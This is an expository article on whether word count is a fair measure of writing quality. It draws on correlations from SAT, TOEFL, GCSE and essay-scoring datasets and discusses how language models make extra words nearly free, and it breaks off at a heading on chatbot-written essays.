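# Text length as a measure of writing quality

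## Why words are counted to judge writing

People have long used text length, usually counted in words, as a proxy for writing quality because length is easier to measure. Testing programs have found that longer essays tend to earn higher marks, and researchers have sorted encyclopedia articles into good and ordinary by length alone. Length and quality often go together, but people disagree about why, and the reason affects when length should be trusted as a proxy.

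In *Size Matters* (2008), Joshua Blumenstock proposed word count as a measure of quality for Wikipedia articles and found that it beat the more complex measures in earlier work. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Size matters*, his rule labeled any article of more than 2,000 words "featured" (the mark Wikipedia's editors give to the articles they think best) and any shorter one ordinary. It was right 96.3% of the time. The summary notes that "featured" is itself a proxy for quality, so strictly the result is only that "long articles are featured, and featured articles are long."

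### What people count

Text length is usually measured in words. Powers (2005), in *Wordiness*, reviewed ten studies of the subject, nine of which used words, and later researchers have mostly done the same so that their results stay comparable. The alternatives are sentences, tokens, and characters, which suit languages written without spaces. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. A thousand English words come to very roughly 1,300 tokens. From here on, text length means the number of words unless another unit is named.

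People count words partly to save money. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006), which describes a program that marks essays, calls the cost and effort of scoring the greatest obstacle to using written answers in large tests. Large tests commonly pay two people to read each essay and a third to settle disagreements, while a word count needs no reader. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, said in the Los Angeles Times article *New SAT* (2005) that he could guess the scores of sample essays from the SAT, the American college entrance test, by their length "even from across a room."

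A machine's word count is also exact and repeatable. The same file gives the same number every time, while a panel of teachers can't guarantee the same score. Hand counts are less reliable. For *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw had temporary staff count the words in 2,820 SAT essays from 2005, with about a tenth of the essays counted twice. The two counts were within two words of each other only 77% of the time, and they differed by more than fifty words in 6% of cases.

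Some writing teachers object to machine scoring on principle. In *Machine Scoring of Student Essays*, critics argue that a college that uses machines to score essays tells its students that human readers are unreliable and expensive, and that student writing matters only for its length, vocabulary and correctness. The same book reports that testing administrators at New Jersey colleges mostly welcomed one such system for its reliability.

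### The vocabulary of testing

Testing specialists have terms for the separate question of whether a count measures the right thing. The construct is what a test aims to measure, which for an essay test is writing quality. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines construct-irrelevant variance as differences in scores that come from extraneous factors and distort what the scores mean. If neat handwriting raises the mark on a test of argument, handwriting is a construct-irrelevant influence.

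A holistic score is a single mark for the whole text, such as the 0 to 6 that each SAT reader gave, while analytic scores are separate marks for traits such as organisation and grammar. The type of score used can change how much length seems to matter. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on primary-school writing in which text length correlated at 0.62 with holistic ratings but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling.

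Those figures are correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line; 0 means no such pattern. In the SAT essays studied by Kobrin and colleagues, the correlation between word count and score was 0.62. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, which is the share of the differences in one measure that the other predicts. Here it is 39% (calculated from the unrounded correlation). That is a lot for a single crude feature, but it leaves plenty of room for error about any one student. Final scores ran from 2 to 12. Guessing the average score for every essay would typically miss by about 1.7 points, and guessing from the word count would still miss by about 1.4.

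A partial correlation is the correlation left between two measures after removing the effect of a third. Take the number of paragraphs in those SAT essays, which correlated at 0.34 with the score. Essays with more paragraphs also had more words (a correlation of 0.45), so paragraphs might matter only because they come with words. For paragraphs *p*, score *s* and words *w*, the formula is

$$r_{ps \cdot w} = \frac{r_{ps} - r_{pw}\, r_{sw}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pw}^2)(1 - r_{sw}^2)}}$$

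and putting in the three published correlations gives about 0.09. Most of the apparent link between paragraphs and scores disappears once word count is held constant. Researchers use the same tool on length itself, to see how much of its link with scores survives when they hold the writer's ability constant.

The remaining statistic measures agreement between markers. A plain correlation will not do for this, because a marker who is always exactly one point harsher than a colleague correlates with that colleague perfectly. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreements that two markers actually have with those they would have by chance, and weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

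$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got an *i* from one marker and a *j* from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each score. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two trained markers who scored German and Swiss students' English essays from 0 to 5 reached 0.67, which Fleckenstein and colleagues call satisfactory.

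### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page, who began a project on grading essays by computer at the University of Connecticut in 1964, gave the clearest account of the role a word count plays in a mark. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page coined two words. A *trin* is a quality of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as the aptness of a writer's word choice, which computers of the time usually could not measure directly. A *prox* is anything the computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words in the essay. Education Week (1995) explained the idea to teachers using length as its example: human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, so a program can use length without being able to read.

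Page had at least four teachers judge each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program counted thirty proxes in each one, and a regression (a procedure that finds the best weight for each predictor) combined the counts to match the teachers' marks. Essay length correlated at 0.32 with judged quality. Several other proxes correlated more strongly on their own, including average word length at 0.51. Yet length got the largest weight of all thirty in the combined equation, presumably because it carried information that the measures of vocabulary did not. Together the thirty proxes correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' judgement. Page then had the program mark 138 essays it had not been fitted to, and compared its marks with those of four human judges. The correlations between pairs of the five ran from 0.44 to 0.61, and a reader could not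 tell from them which of the five was the program.

The approach was attractive because it required no theory of why longer essays got better marks. The lack of a theory also left it open to what Attali and Burstein, following Page and a later co-author, call the construct objection, that the proxes, or measurable stand-ins, are not what is really important in an essay. Attali and Burstein point out that a scorer that looks only at length can agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another, yet is plainly not valid. Good agreement shows that a prox tracks the marks, but whether it tracks the trin, the intrinsic quality it stands in for, depends on what the markers were responding to.

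### Two readings of one correlation

Fleckenstein and colleagues describe two rival explanations for the correlation between text length and marks. The first, the *appropriate heuristic*, is that length is a fair sign of quality, so markers who respond to it are picking up real differences in the writing. The second, *judgement bias*, is that length is wholly or partly irrelevant to writing ability and the correlation comes from errors in markers' judgement.

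Two easily confused arguments support treating length as a fair sign of writing quality. The first is that developing an idea takes space. Kobrin and colleagues, who worked for the SAT's owner, the College Board, argue that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that SAT markers are told to look for such development, among other things. A claim with a reason and an example takes more words than a bare claim. The second argument is that people who write easily produce more in a fixed time, and writing easily is arguably part of writing well. This argument is stronger in a foreign language, where weak writers spend so much attention on finding words and forms that they have little left for content.

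The case for bias rests first on the strong correlation between markers' scores and essay length, which appears even when the scoring guide does not mention length. Perelman complained that the SAT essay encouraged wordiness, citing among other evidence a verbose sample essay that received a perfect 6 despite a conclusion Perelman found ridiculous. Powers likewise treats length as a possible threat to the validity of written tests. Kobrin and colleagues reply that an essay did not have to be long to score well, since one of 220 words scored 11 out of 12 when the average length was 290. This is a fair reply to the claim that length decides the mark, but it is weak evidence against a subtler bias, because a marker who favours long essays will still give some short ones high scores.

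A correlation between essay length and score cannot show whether markers reward length itself. The two will correlate if markers simply like long essays, but also if good writers write more and markers reward only good writing. Controlling for measures of the writer's ability helps somewhat, but no set of measures captures all of writing ability, so any remaining link might be bias or might be skill that the measures missed. Kobrin and colleagues propose testing this more directly by constructing essays on the same topic with the same examples, differing only in length, and having markers score them in the usual way.

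The two readings can also both be partly true, and I would guess this is the usual situation<br>

 for most written tests. Fleckenstein and colleagues allow that length may carry relevant and irrelevant information at once, in a mix that depends on the task. A short time limit makes fluency count for more. Genre matters as well: an argumentative essay needs room for its argument, whereas readers expect an e-mail to be concise and may find a long one rambling.

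### When words cost the writer nothing

The fluency argument tacitly assumes that producing words takes effort. Economists' standard account of why that matters goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job-market signals. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies it to written job applications. Writing a good application takes effort, which able workers find easier than weak ones do. Able workers therefore put in more effort and send better applications, so employers can infer ability from the applications. A timed essay works in much the same way. A weak writer cannot fill two pages in 25 minutes, even if they want to, so filled pages are evidence of skill.

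*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of the impressions people form from written messages, lists three qualities that make a signal look costly: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and it requires some sacrifice from the sender. A handwritten apology has more of all three than a text message. Generative AI may weaken all three in writing generally, but the study finds that readers still form overly positive impressions of senders.

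Galdin and Silbert studied proposals for coding jobs on the freelance platform Freelancer.com. After the release of ChatGPT, the average proposal grew from 89 words to 111, while the average time a worker took to read the job post and apply fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. The signal they tested, however, was a language model's rating of how closely a proposal addressed the particular job, not the proposal's length. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on this measure raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for a higher score, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

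Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar drop on the same platform with a different measure of tailoring. After the platform introduced a tool that wrote cover letters, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, which makes sense because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. Employers gave more weight to workers' past records instead.

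*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints and scored the complexity of their prose by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers that showed signs of a model's help. The researchers detected that help statistically, from abstracts alone, and do not claim to have shown cause. Complexity is different from word count, but both are surface features that used to take effort, so length has probably become a less reliable sign of quality too.

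Extra words cost almost nothing when a language model writes by itself. OpenAI lists output from its GPT-6 models at between $0.50 and $50 per million tokens, so an extra thousand words costs about six and a half cents on the most expensive model and less than a tenth of a cent on the cheapest. A model also has no time limit and doesn't get tired. The fluency argument therefore fails for language models, because writing 800 words instead of 200 is no evidence of greater skill.

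The argument that longer texts develop their ideas more fully is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the effort of writing. Three reasons take more words than one, even when a model writes them, so a model's longer answer may well contain more. But a model can just as easily restate one reason three times, and the word count will be the same.

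## How closely essay length tracks human scores

Kobrin and colleagues chose 2,820 SAT essays to represent the students who took the test, so their correlation of 0.62 between word count and score is a good estimate for an ordinary group of candidates. The essays answered six questions, and the correlation for individual questions ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, a shared variance of 32% to 46%. Across groups of students, it ranged from 0.59 (Black and Hispanic students) to 0.65 (male and Asian students), and differences that small could be due to chance.

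Other visible features explained little that word count did not. Kobrin and colleagues recorded the number of paragraphs, whether the essay ran onto a second page, and whether the student wrote in the first person. Adding all three to word count raised the share of the differences in scores that could be explained from 39% to 42%. Essays that reached a second page averaged 7.4 points and the rest averaged 5.3. After an adjustment for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. When two essays have the same word count, larger or more widely spaced handwriting is what pushes one onto a second page, so markers may have responded to how long an essay looked. But the remaining gap could also be an effect of word count, because a straight-line adjustment may not deal properly with very short essays.

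Length had a much weaker correlation with the whole SAT writing score, which combined the essay with 49 multiple-choice questions, than with the essay score alone (0.42 against 0.62). The 0.42 correlation amounts to a shared variance of 18%, and all of it seems to come through the essay score, which correlated with the whole score at 0.73. If length were connected with the whole score only through the essay score, the expected correlation would be 0.62 × 0.73, or 0.45, slightly more than the actual figure. With the essay score held constant, the partial correlation between length and the whole score is about −0.06. Among students with the same essay score, those who wrote more did no better on the multiple-choice questions.

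This is some evidence against treating length as a sign of general skill with language. If it were, people who wrote longer essays should also have done slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, because essay scores are noisy and length would have captured some of the skill they missed. But writing quickly may be a real skill that multiple-choice questions don't test.

### "Right over 90 percent of the time"

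Les Perelman's estimate was far higher. In March 2005 he heard a panel discuss the new test at a writing conference, suspected that longer essays always scored higher, and counted the words in the samples. Winerip reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (2005) that Perelman then studied every graded sample the College Board had made public: 15 in a booklet for schools, 23 on its website and 16 "anchor" essays used to train markers. The shortest essays, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman said that someone who graded by length without reading the essays would be "right over 90 percent of the time." He told Connecticut Public (2005) that the correlation was "the highest I've ever seen in test data."

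Kobrin and colleagues replied that the true correlation is not nearly so high. They were right, but 90% and 39% measure different things. Perelman's 90% is a hit rate, the share of essays for which a guess is correct, while 39% is the share of the variance in scores that length accounts for. The College Board's data allow a rough estimate of the hit rate if a guess counts as right when it lands within one point on the 2-to-12 scale, which is half a point on the six-point scale that each marker used. Assuming the errors follow a normal curve, a guess based on word count would be right about 54% of the time, compared with about 43% for guessing the average score for every essay. A 90% hit rate would require a correlation of more than 0.9 between length and score.

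Perelman's choice of essays probably explains much of the gap. Sample essays exist to show what each score looks like, so a set of them contains far more 1s and 6s than real candidates produce. A wider spread of scores raises a correlation even if the markers behave in exactly the same way. The usual formula for this effect is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the ordinary group, $r'$ is the correlation in the selected one, and $u$ is how many times wider the scores spread in the selected group. Essays spread evenly from 1 to 6 have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 1.71 points. The real SAT scores, halved to fit the same scale, have one of about 0.87, so $u$ is about 1.96. Starting from 0.62, the formula gives 0.84. A correlation like that would look overwhelming in a spreadsheet of a few dozen essays.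 Sample essays are presumably also clear cases of their score, which would push the figure higher still.

Perelman later gave a lower estimate in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, which put the shared variance between length and score at 40% to 60% for essays written in 25 minutes, and much lower when writers have more time. The College Board's 39% is just below that range. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about what the correlation meant rather than how large it was.

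### What a hundred words are worth

Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to convert this one into points. The best straight-line prediction of the score rises with each extra word by the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, which were 1.7 points for scores and 81.5 words for length:

$$0.62 \times \frac{1.7}{81.5} \approx 0.013 \text{ points per word}$$

On the 2-to-12 scale, essays score about 1.3 points higher for every extra 100 words. Individual scores vary widely around this trend line, typically by 1.36 points. One student earned a perfect 12 with a 329-word essay, though the line predicts 7.6 for that length.

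The scatter limits what length can tell a reader about any two essays. Take two that are 100 words apart. Both scatter, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.36 × √2, or about 1.93 points. If the errors are normal and independent, the chance that the longer essay scores higher is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.3}{1.93}\right) \approx 0.75$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. The same sum for other distances gives:

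| Difference in length | Expected difference in score | Chance that the longer essay scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.6 points | 63% |
| 100 words | 1.3 points | 75% |
| 200 words | 2.6 points | 91% |
| 300 words | 3.9 points | 98% |

These percentages are calculated as if scores were continuous. Real SAT scores are whole numbers, so some pairs tie, and the longer essay scores higher a little less often than the table suggests.

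When two essays differ greatly in length, like the 100-word and 400-word essays at the two ends of Perelman's samples, the longer one almost always scores higher. Most pairs are much closer in length. If lengths follow a normal curve, half of all pairs of SAT essays differ by less than about 80 words, and the longer of two randomly chosen essays scores higher about 71% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but it is a poor way to decide between two students.

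The sum compares essays by different people, so it says nothing about what would happen if one student added 100 words to one essay.

### Other tests and other markers

The SAT figure is typical. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that most of the studies Powers reviewed found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, meaning that length and score shared 25% to 49% of their variance. Kobrin and colleagues cite four studies published between 1987 and 1994, with an average correlation in the 0.60s. Powers called his review selective, so the literature as a whole may not fall in this range, but later surveys also describe length as an unusually strong predictor. In *Linguistic features in writing quality and development* (2020), Crossley calls text length "likely the strongest predictor of writing development and quality" but sets it aside because the survey is about vocabulary, sentence structure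 and the links between sentences.

The correlation between two human markers' scores is a useful benchmark for essay length. *Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency* (Crossley, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) cites two studies of essays by second-language writers. In one, which used essays from the TOEFL (the Test of English as a Foreign Language), two markers' scores correlated at 0.70. In the other, they correlated at 0.64 on one topic and 0.67 on another. Compared with those figures, length's correlation of 0.62 looks remarkably high for a measure that ignores what an essay says.

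The comparison somewhat overstates how well length predicts scores. An SAT essay score is normally the sum of two markers' scores, and adding them cancels out some of each marker's quirks, so the sum is easier to predict than one marker's score. If SAT markers' scores also correlated with each other at 0.70, the correlation between length and a single marker's score would be about 0.57. A second marker's score would still predict the first marker's better than word count does, but probably by less than most writing teachers would expect.

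### Length and the separate trait scores

The highest correlations come from the TOEFL. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, studied 465 essays on each of two questions. The first was whether history and literature are more important to study than science and mathematics, and the second was about children who spend a lot of time practising sports. Each essay already had a holistic score from the real test, which was the average of two markers' scores. Lee and colleagues had markers add six analytic scores. The table gives the correlations, with the first question before the slash and the second after it.

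| Score | With length | With the holistic score | With the holistic score, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.89 / 0.90 | | |
| Development | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Organisation | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| Vocabulary | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
| Sentence variety | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.49 / 0.48 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
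| Mechanics (such as spelling) | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.90 means that length and score share 81% of their variance, about twice the SAT figure. Part of the difference comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the essays. For each question they took 200 at random and picked another 265 to cover every score from 1 to 6, including the rare 1s. The holistic scores were therefore more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 0.87 for the SAT on the same six-point scale. If we use the earlier formula in reverse to adjust for the SAT's narrower spread, the TOEFL correlation falls from 0.90 to about 0.79.

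That is still well above 0.62. The remaining gap may exist because the candidates were writing in a foreign language. If the fluency argument is right, length should separate weak writers from strong ones more sharply among them than among American students, most of whom grew up with English.

The correlations between length and the analytic scores also call for caution because of how short essays were marked. Lee and colleagues told their markers to give essays of less than about 90 words the lowest score on every trait, on the grounds that such short texts offer too little to judge. An 80-word essay with no spelling mistakes therefore got a 1 for mechanics. The essays averaged about 210 words with a standard deviation of about 105, so the rule may have applied to about one essay in eight. It could easily account for part of the correlation of 0.60 to 0.67 between length and mechanics. In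 the primary-school research that Fleckenstein and colleagues describe, length had almost no link with grammar and spelling. The rule can't explain the 0.90 correlation between length and the holistic scores, because those scores came from the real test.

Lee and colleagues then removed the effect of length from the correlations. They took out both the word count and its square. Including the square allows the line between length and score to bend, as it would if an extra fifty words helped a 100-word essay more than a 400-word one. On both questions the correlation between the holistic score and the development score fell from 0.88 to 0.35, which in shared variance is a fall from 77% to 12%. The plain word count does most of this. For the first question, the partial correlation formula gives

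$$\frac{0.88 - 0.89 \times 0.88}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.89^2)(1 - 0.88^2)}} \approx 0.45$$

and allowing for the bend accounts for the rest.

So the development score and the holistic score agree largely because both rise with length, and the development score adds little information to the holistic score and the word count. Before the adjustment for length, almost no trait correlated more strongly with the holistic score than development did. Afterwards, vocabulary, sentence variety and grammar all did, which suggests that markers gave higher scores to better English even among essays of the same length. Lee and colleagues conclude that length is largely responsible for the high correlations among all these scores, and suggest that analytic scores might become more distinct and more useful if a test restricted length.

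For 400 of the 465 essays on each question, one group of markers scored development and organisation, and another scored the four language traits. One marker's general impression of an essay therefore can't explain the pattern.

However, I think the 0.35 understates what the development scores measure. Developing an idea takes words, so an adjustment that removes length also removes some real development. Lee and colleagues also estimate that disagreement between markers accounts for 12% to 15% of the differences in the development scores. Length accounts for 77%, so at least half of the remaining 23% is noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. A perfectly reliable development score might correlate much more strongly with the holistic score after the same adjustment.

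In the few essays where length and mechanics diverged, holistic scores clearly followed length more closely than mechanics. On the first question, 14 essays scored high on everything except mechanics, which averaged 2.6 out of 5. They averaged 371 words and a holistic score of 5.2 out of 6. Another 18 essays had good mechanics (3.9) but low scores elsewhere, and they averaged 131 words and a holistic score of 2.8. The second question produced two similar groups. However, the long essays also had much better scores for vocabulary and grammar, so length may not be the reason for their high holistic scores.

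### Counting ideas instead of words

If longer texts score well because they contain more ideas, then counting ideas should predict scores better than counting words. Weston, Crossley and colleagues (2011), in *Number of Words versus Number of Ideas*, tested this with 247 freewrites by 105 pupils at a high school in New York State. In a freewrite, the writer puts down as many ideas as possible in a short time, here five minutes, with little regard for the usual rules of writing. Two writing instructors scored the texts for relevant ideas, suitable examples and variety of language. A text didn't need good organisation or grammar to score well, so the task should have favoured a count of ideas over a count of words.

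Weston and colleagues measured ideas by counting propositions. A proposition is a basic unit of meaning, made up of a predicate and the things it applies to. "She submitted the paper to the conference" contains one, in which the predicate "submitted" applies to the person, the paper and the conference. A program labelled each word with its part of speech and counted the kinds that usually signal a proposition, without analysing what the text meant.

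The proposition count and the word count were almost the same measure, with a correlation of 0.957 in the 164 freewrites that Weston and colleagues used to build their model. The model combined the proposition count with a measure of how often sentences repeat each other's words, and they compared it with an earlier model that used the word count instead. In the 83 freewrites held back for testing, the model with propositions explained 24.5% of the differences in scores and the model with words explained 21%. In all 247 freewrites, the model with propositions explained 37% and the model with words explained 41%. Even in the 83 test texts, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was slightly higher for words (0.469 against 0.455). Neither model was clearly better, and Weston and colleagues kept the word count because words are much easier to count.

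Figures from samples this small are also unstable. The model with propositions explained 49% of the differences among the texts used to build it, but only half as much among the test texts.

The result gives some support to the argument that expressing more ideas takes more words. When pupils write quickly and have no reason to pad, longer texts do contain more propositions. But the program couldn't detect repetition. A sentence that restates an earlier point adds propositions as well as words, so padding would raise both counts. The number of *different* relevant ideas would be a fairer measure to compare with word count, but a program that only labels parts of speech can't count them.

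Teachers also count words to follow a child's progress. In curriculum-based measurement, which developed in American special education, pupils write for a few minutes at regular intervals and the teacher scores each sample with a count. The simplest is total words written. Other counts reflect accuracy by including only correctly spelled words, or pairs of neighbouring words that are correct both in themselves and together. Correlations across pupils, such as those in the freewriting study, are only indirect evidence for this use. They show that pupils who write more tend to get higher scores than their classmates, but the teacher needs to know whether a child who writes more in March than in January has become a better writer.

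## When the link between length and score weakens

The SAT correlation of 0.62 comes from a task in which students had 25 minutes, a question they hadn't seen before and no target length. The correlation differs on other tasks, and Perelman argues that the time allowed explains much of the difference. The table gives his estimates of the variance that length and score share, with the equivalent correlations.

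| Time to write | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40% to 60% | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

Perelman argues that when students must write quickly about something they have hardly thought about, their marks depend mainly on how much they write. The link should weaken when students have more time and when they know the subject. As an example of both conditions, Perelman cites a 1990 study by Norton, in which 98 first-year psychology students wrote coursework essays with no time limit but a maximum of 1,250 words. Length and grade shared only 1.7% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.13. Grades rose instead with the time students spent, the number of books they used and the number of references they cited.

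### Is it the time?

Perelman's estimates come from College Board reports, an unpublished study by Milo Beckman, and tests that Perelman gave at MIT, so the writers, questions and markers change along with the time limit. MIT students presumably differ less in writing skill than SAT candidates do, and that alone could lower the correlation. The 25-minute figures also vary by 20 percentage points, as much as the gap between the lowest of them and the one-hour figure.

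Two English literature exams in Britain only partly fit the table. Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks?* studied a GCSE exam, usually taken at 16, in which candidates wrote one essay in 45 minutes. Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks at A level?* (2018) studied an exam in which older candidates wrote two essays in two hours. Word count and marks correlated at 0.46 in the first exam and 0.47 in the second, based on about 5,000 scripts from each. Both correlations are close to Perelman's figure for one hour, but the extra 15 minutes per essay made almost no difference. Candidates had also studied the subject beforehand, so the time limit may not explain why the correlations were lower than the SAT's.

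The exams also suggest that markers expect more when writers have more time. GCSE candidates averaged roughly 600 words, and marks stopped rising beyond about 700. A-level candidates averaged just over 1,000 words per essay, and their marks levelled off at about 1,300. If a fixed number of words were enough to answer well, marks should have levelled off at more similar lengths in the two exams, though A-level questions may simply need longer answers. One A-level candidate filled an 11-page booklet and four extension booklets and got an E, while others got an A* with two essays of just over three pages each.

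The link between length and score may persist even when writers have three hours. Reeves, in *The Longer the Answer, The Higher The Law Exam Grade*, reports a study of first-year law exams in which 923 extra words went with only a small rise in grade, from 3.3 to 3.4.

A better test of Perelman's explanation would give the same people different amounts of time. Powers and Fowles (1997), in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, did this for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. They paid 304 volunteers to write two essays each, one in 40 minutes and one in 60, and varied which came first. Two markers scored each essay from 1 to 6. With the extra 20 minutes, the sum of the two scores was 0.9 points higher on average, or 0.43 standard deviations.

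Powers and Fowles don't report the length of the essays, so their results can't show whether length predicted scores less well at 60 minutes than at 40. Perelman describes the decline as exponential, and an exponential curve through 50% at 25 minutes and 20% at an hour gives about 34% at 40 minutes. A fall from 34% to 20% would probably have shown up with some 300 essays at each limit.

Two of the results that Powers and Fowles do report give Perelman no support. He attributes much of the agreement between markers of short timed essays to length, so if he is right, agreement should fall as the time limit rises. The correlation between the two markers' scores hardly changed, from 0.78 for the 40-minute essays to 0.77 for the 60-minute ones. Extra time should also help slow writers catch up if speed is holding them back, but volunteers who called themselves fast writers outscored self-described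 slow writers by about 1.4 points at 40 minutes and 1.5 at 60. This evidence is only indirect, because 20 extra minutes is very little compared with three days, and Powers and Fowles suspect that the "fast" writers may simply have been better writers.

### When every essay is about the same length

Outside timed tests, as Perelman points out, most writing tasks come with a length range, such as 250 to 300 words. A range like that weakens the correlation even if the markers don't change at all. Suppose that an essay's score *s* depends on its word count *w* as follows:

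$$s = a + b\,w + e$$

Here *a* is a constant, *b* is the number of points that go with each extra word, and *e* covers everything else that affects the score. If *e* is unrelated to length, the correlation between length and score is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_w}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where σ stands for a standard deviation. A word limit makes the lengths more alike, so it reduces $\sigma_w$. If *b* and $\sigma_e$ stay the same, the correlation has to fall, because length now accounts for less of the variation in scores. Statisticians call this range restriction.

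The earlier formula for Perelman's sample essays gives the size of the fall, with *u* now standing for the new spread of lengths divided by the old one. If a limit halved the spread of SAT essays, from 81.5 words to about 41, the correlation would be

$$r' = \frac{0.5 \times 0.62}{\sqrt{1 - 0.62^2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.62^2}} \approx 0.37$$

Shared variance would drop from 39% to about 14%, but an extra hundred words would still be associated with 1.3 more points. A weaker correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that markers care less about length. Researchers who want to compare tasks should also report the points per hundred words, because a word limit does not change that figure in this model.

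Range restriction could account for much of Norton's result. It would have to shrink the spread of lengths to a sixth of the SAT's to bring the correlation down from 0.62 to 0.13 by itself. The standard deviation of SAT essays is 28% of their average length, and a sixth of that is less than 5%, or about 55 words for a 1,200-word essay. That seems very narrow, even for students writing up to a limit. But an estimate from 98 essays is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation reaches 0.32. Range restriction could produce a correlation of 0.32 by shrinking the spread to a little over two-fifths of the SAT's. Norton's tutors may have cared about length much less than the SAT's markers did, but the low correlation isn't enough to establish that they did.

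### Two collections of essays

The largest contrast is between two collections that researchers use to develop essay-scoring programs. ASAP, released for a competition in 2012, contains about 13,000 texts by American pupils in grades 7 to 10. In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng (2024) scored 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English as a foreign language. The vast majority of these essays are 500 to 600 words long.

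Li and Ng tested 86 measurable features in both ASAP and ICLE++, including word counts from two tools. With one tool, the correlation between word count and overall quality was 0.574 in ASAP and 0.055 in ICLE++. With the other, it was 0.290 in ASAP and 0.080 in ICLE++.

The ASAP figures understate the link because they pool eight questions with average lengths from 94 to 605 words. A 150-word answer may be long for one question and short for another. When each question was analysed separately, word count correlated with quality at 0.66 to 0.82 on six of the eight. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models marked answers by other models. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but the models that wrote more did no better overall.

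The narrow range of essay lengths in ICLE++ must explain part of the contrast between the collections. If nine in ten of its essays are between 500 and 600 words long, their standard deviation is about 30 words. A spread that narrow would reduce the SAT's correlation of 0.62 to between roughly 0.15 and 0.28, depending on whether the spreads are compared in words or as a share of average length. The actual correlations are lower, so the ICLE++ markers probably gave length less weight too. Their scoring guide may have encouraged this, since its top two levels require an essay to convey its ideas concisely. Li and Ng also told them to score ten separate traits before giving the overall mark.

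In ICLE++, development still correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, behind only persuasiveness at 0.72. The same people gave both kinds of score, which probably raises these figures somewhat. Even so, the result differs from that for the TOEFL essays in the last section, where the development score was hard to tell apart from length (a correlation of 0.88). Markers notice that essays of nearly equal length can differ a good deal in how well they develop their ideas, so length can stand in for development only when the lengths differ enough.

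The ICLE++ result also limits Fleckenstein and colleagues' argument that length is an especially good sign of skill in a foreign language. The ICLE++ writers were learners, like the TOEFL candidates, yet the length of their essays was almost unrelated to their scores. Learners who struggle with the language should write more slowly, and so produce shorter essays in a timed test. But most university students will reach a 500-word target if they have enough time, so the final word count no longer shows how hard they found the writing.

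Scoring programs may also do worse when length is no longer a clue to the score. One leading program had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 on ASAP and 0.40 on ICLE++, but the collections differ in many other ways, including the number of essays available for training.

### What kind of text it is

ASAP also allows a rough comparison of genres. Two of its questions asked for a persuasive letter to a newspaper, four were about a passage that pupils had read, and two asked for a story. For the letters, the correlation between word count and quality was 0.80 on one question and at most 0.68 on the other. For the reading questions, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. The stories had the lowest correlations, 0.66 and at most 0.61. This fits the idea that a story can succeed at a shorter length than an argument, but the gap is small and could come from differences between the scoring guides.

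E-mails should depart further from the pattern because readers expect them to be concise. Scores might rise with length until a message contains everything the reader needs, then fall. The rise and fall could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even if the markers cared a great deal about length. Researchers would need to plot scores against length before concluding that length didn't matter.

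### Essays written with a chatbot

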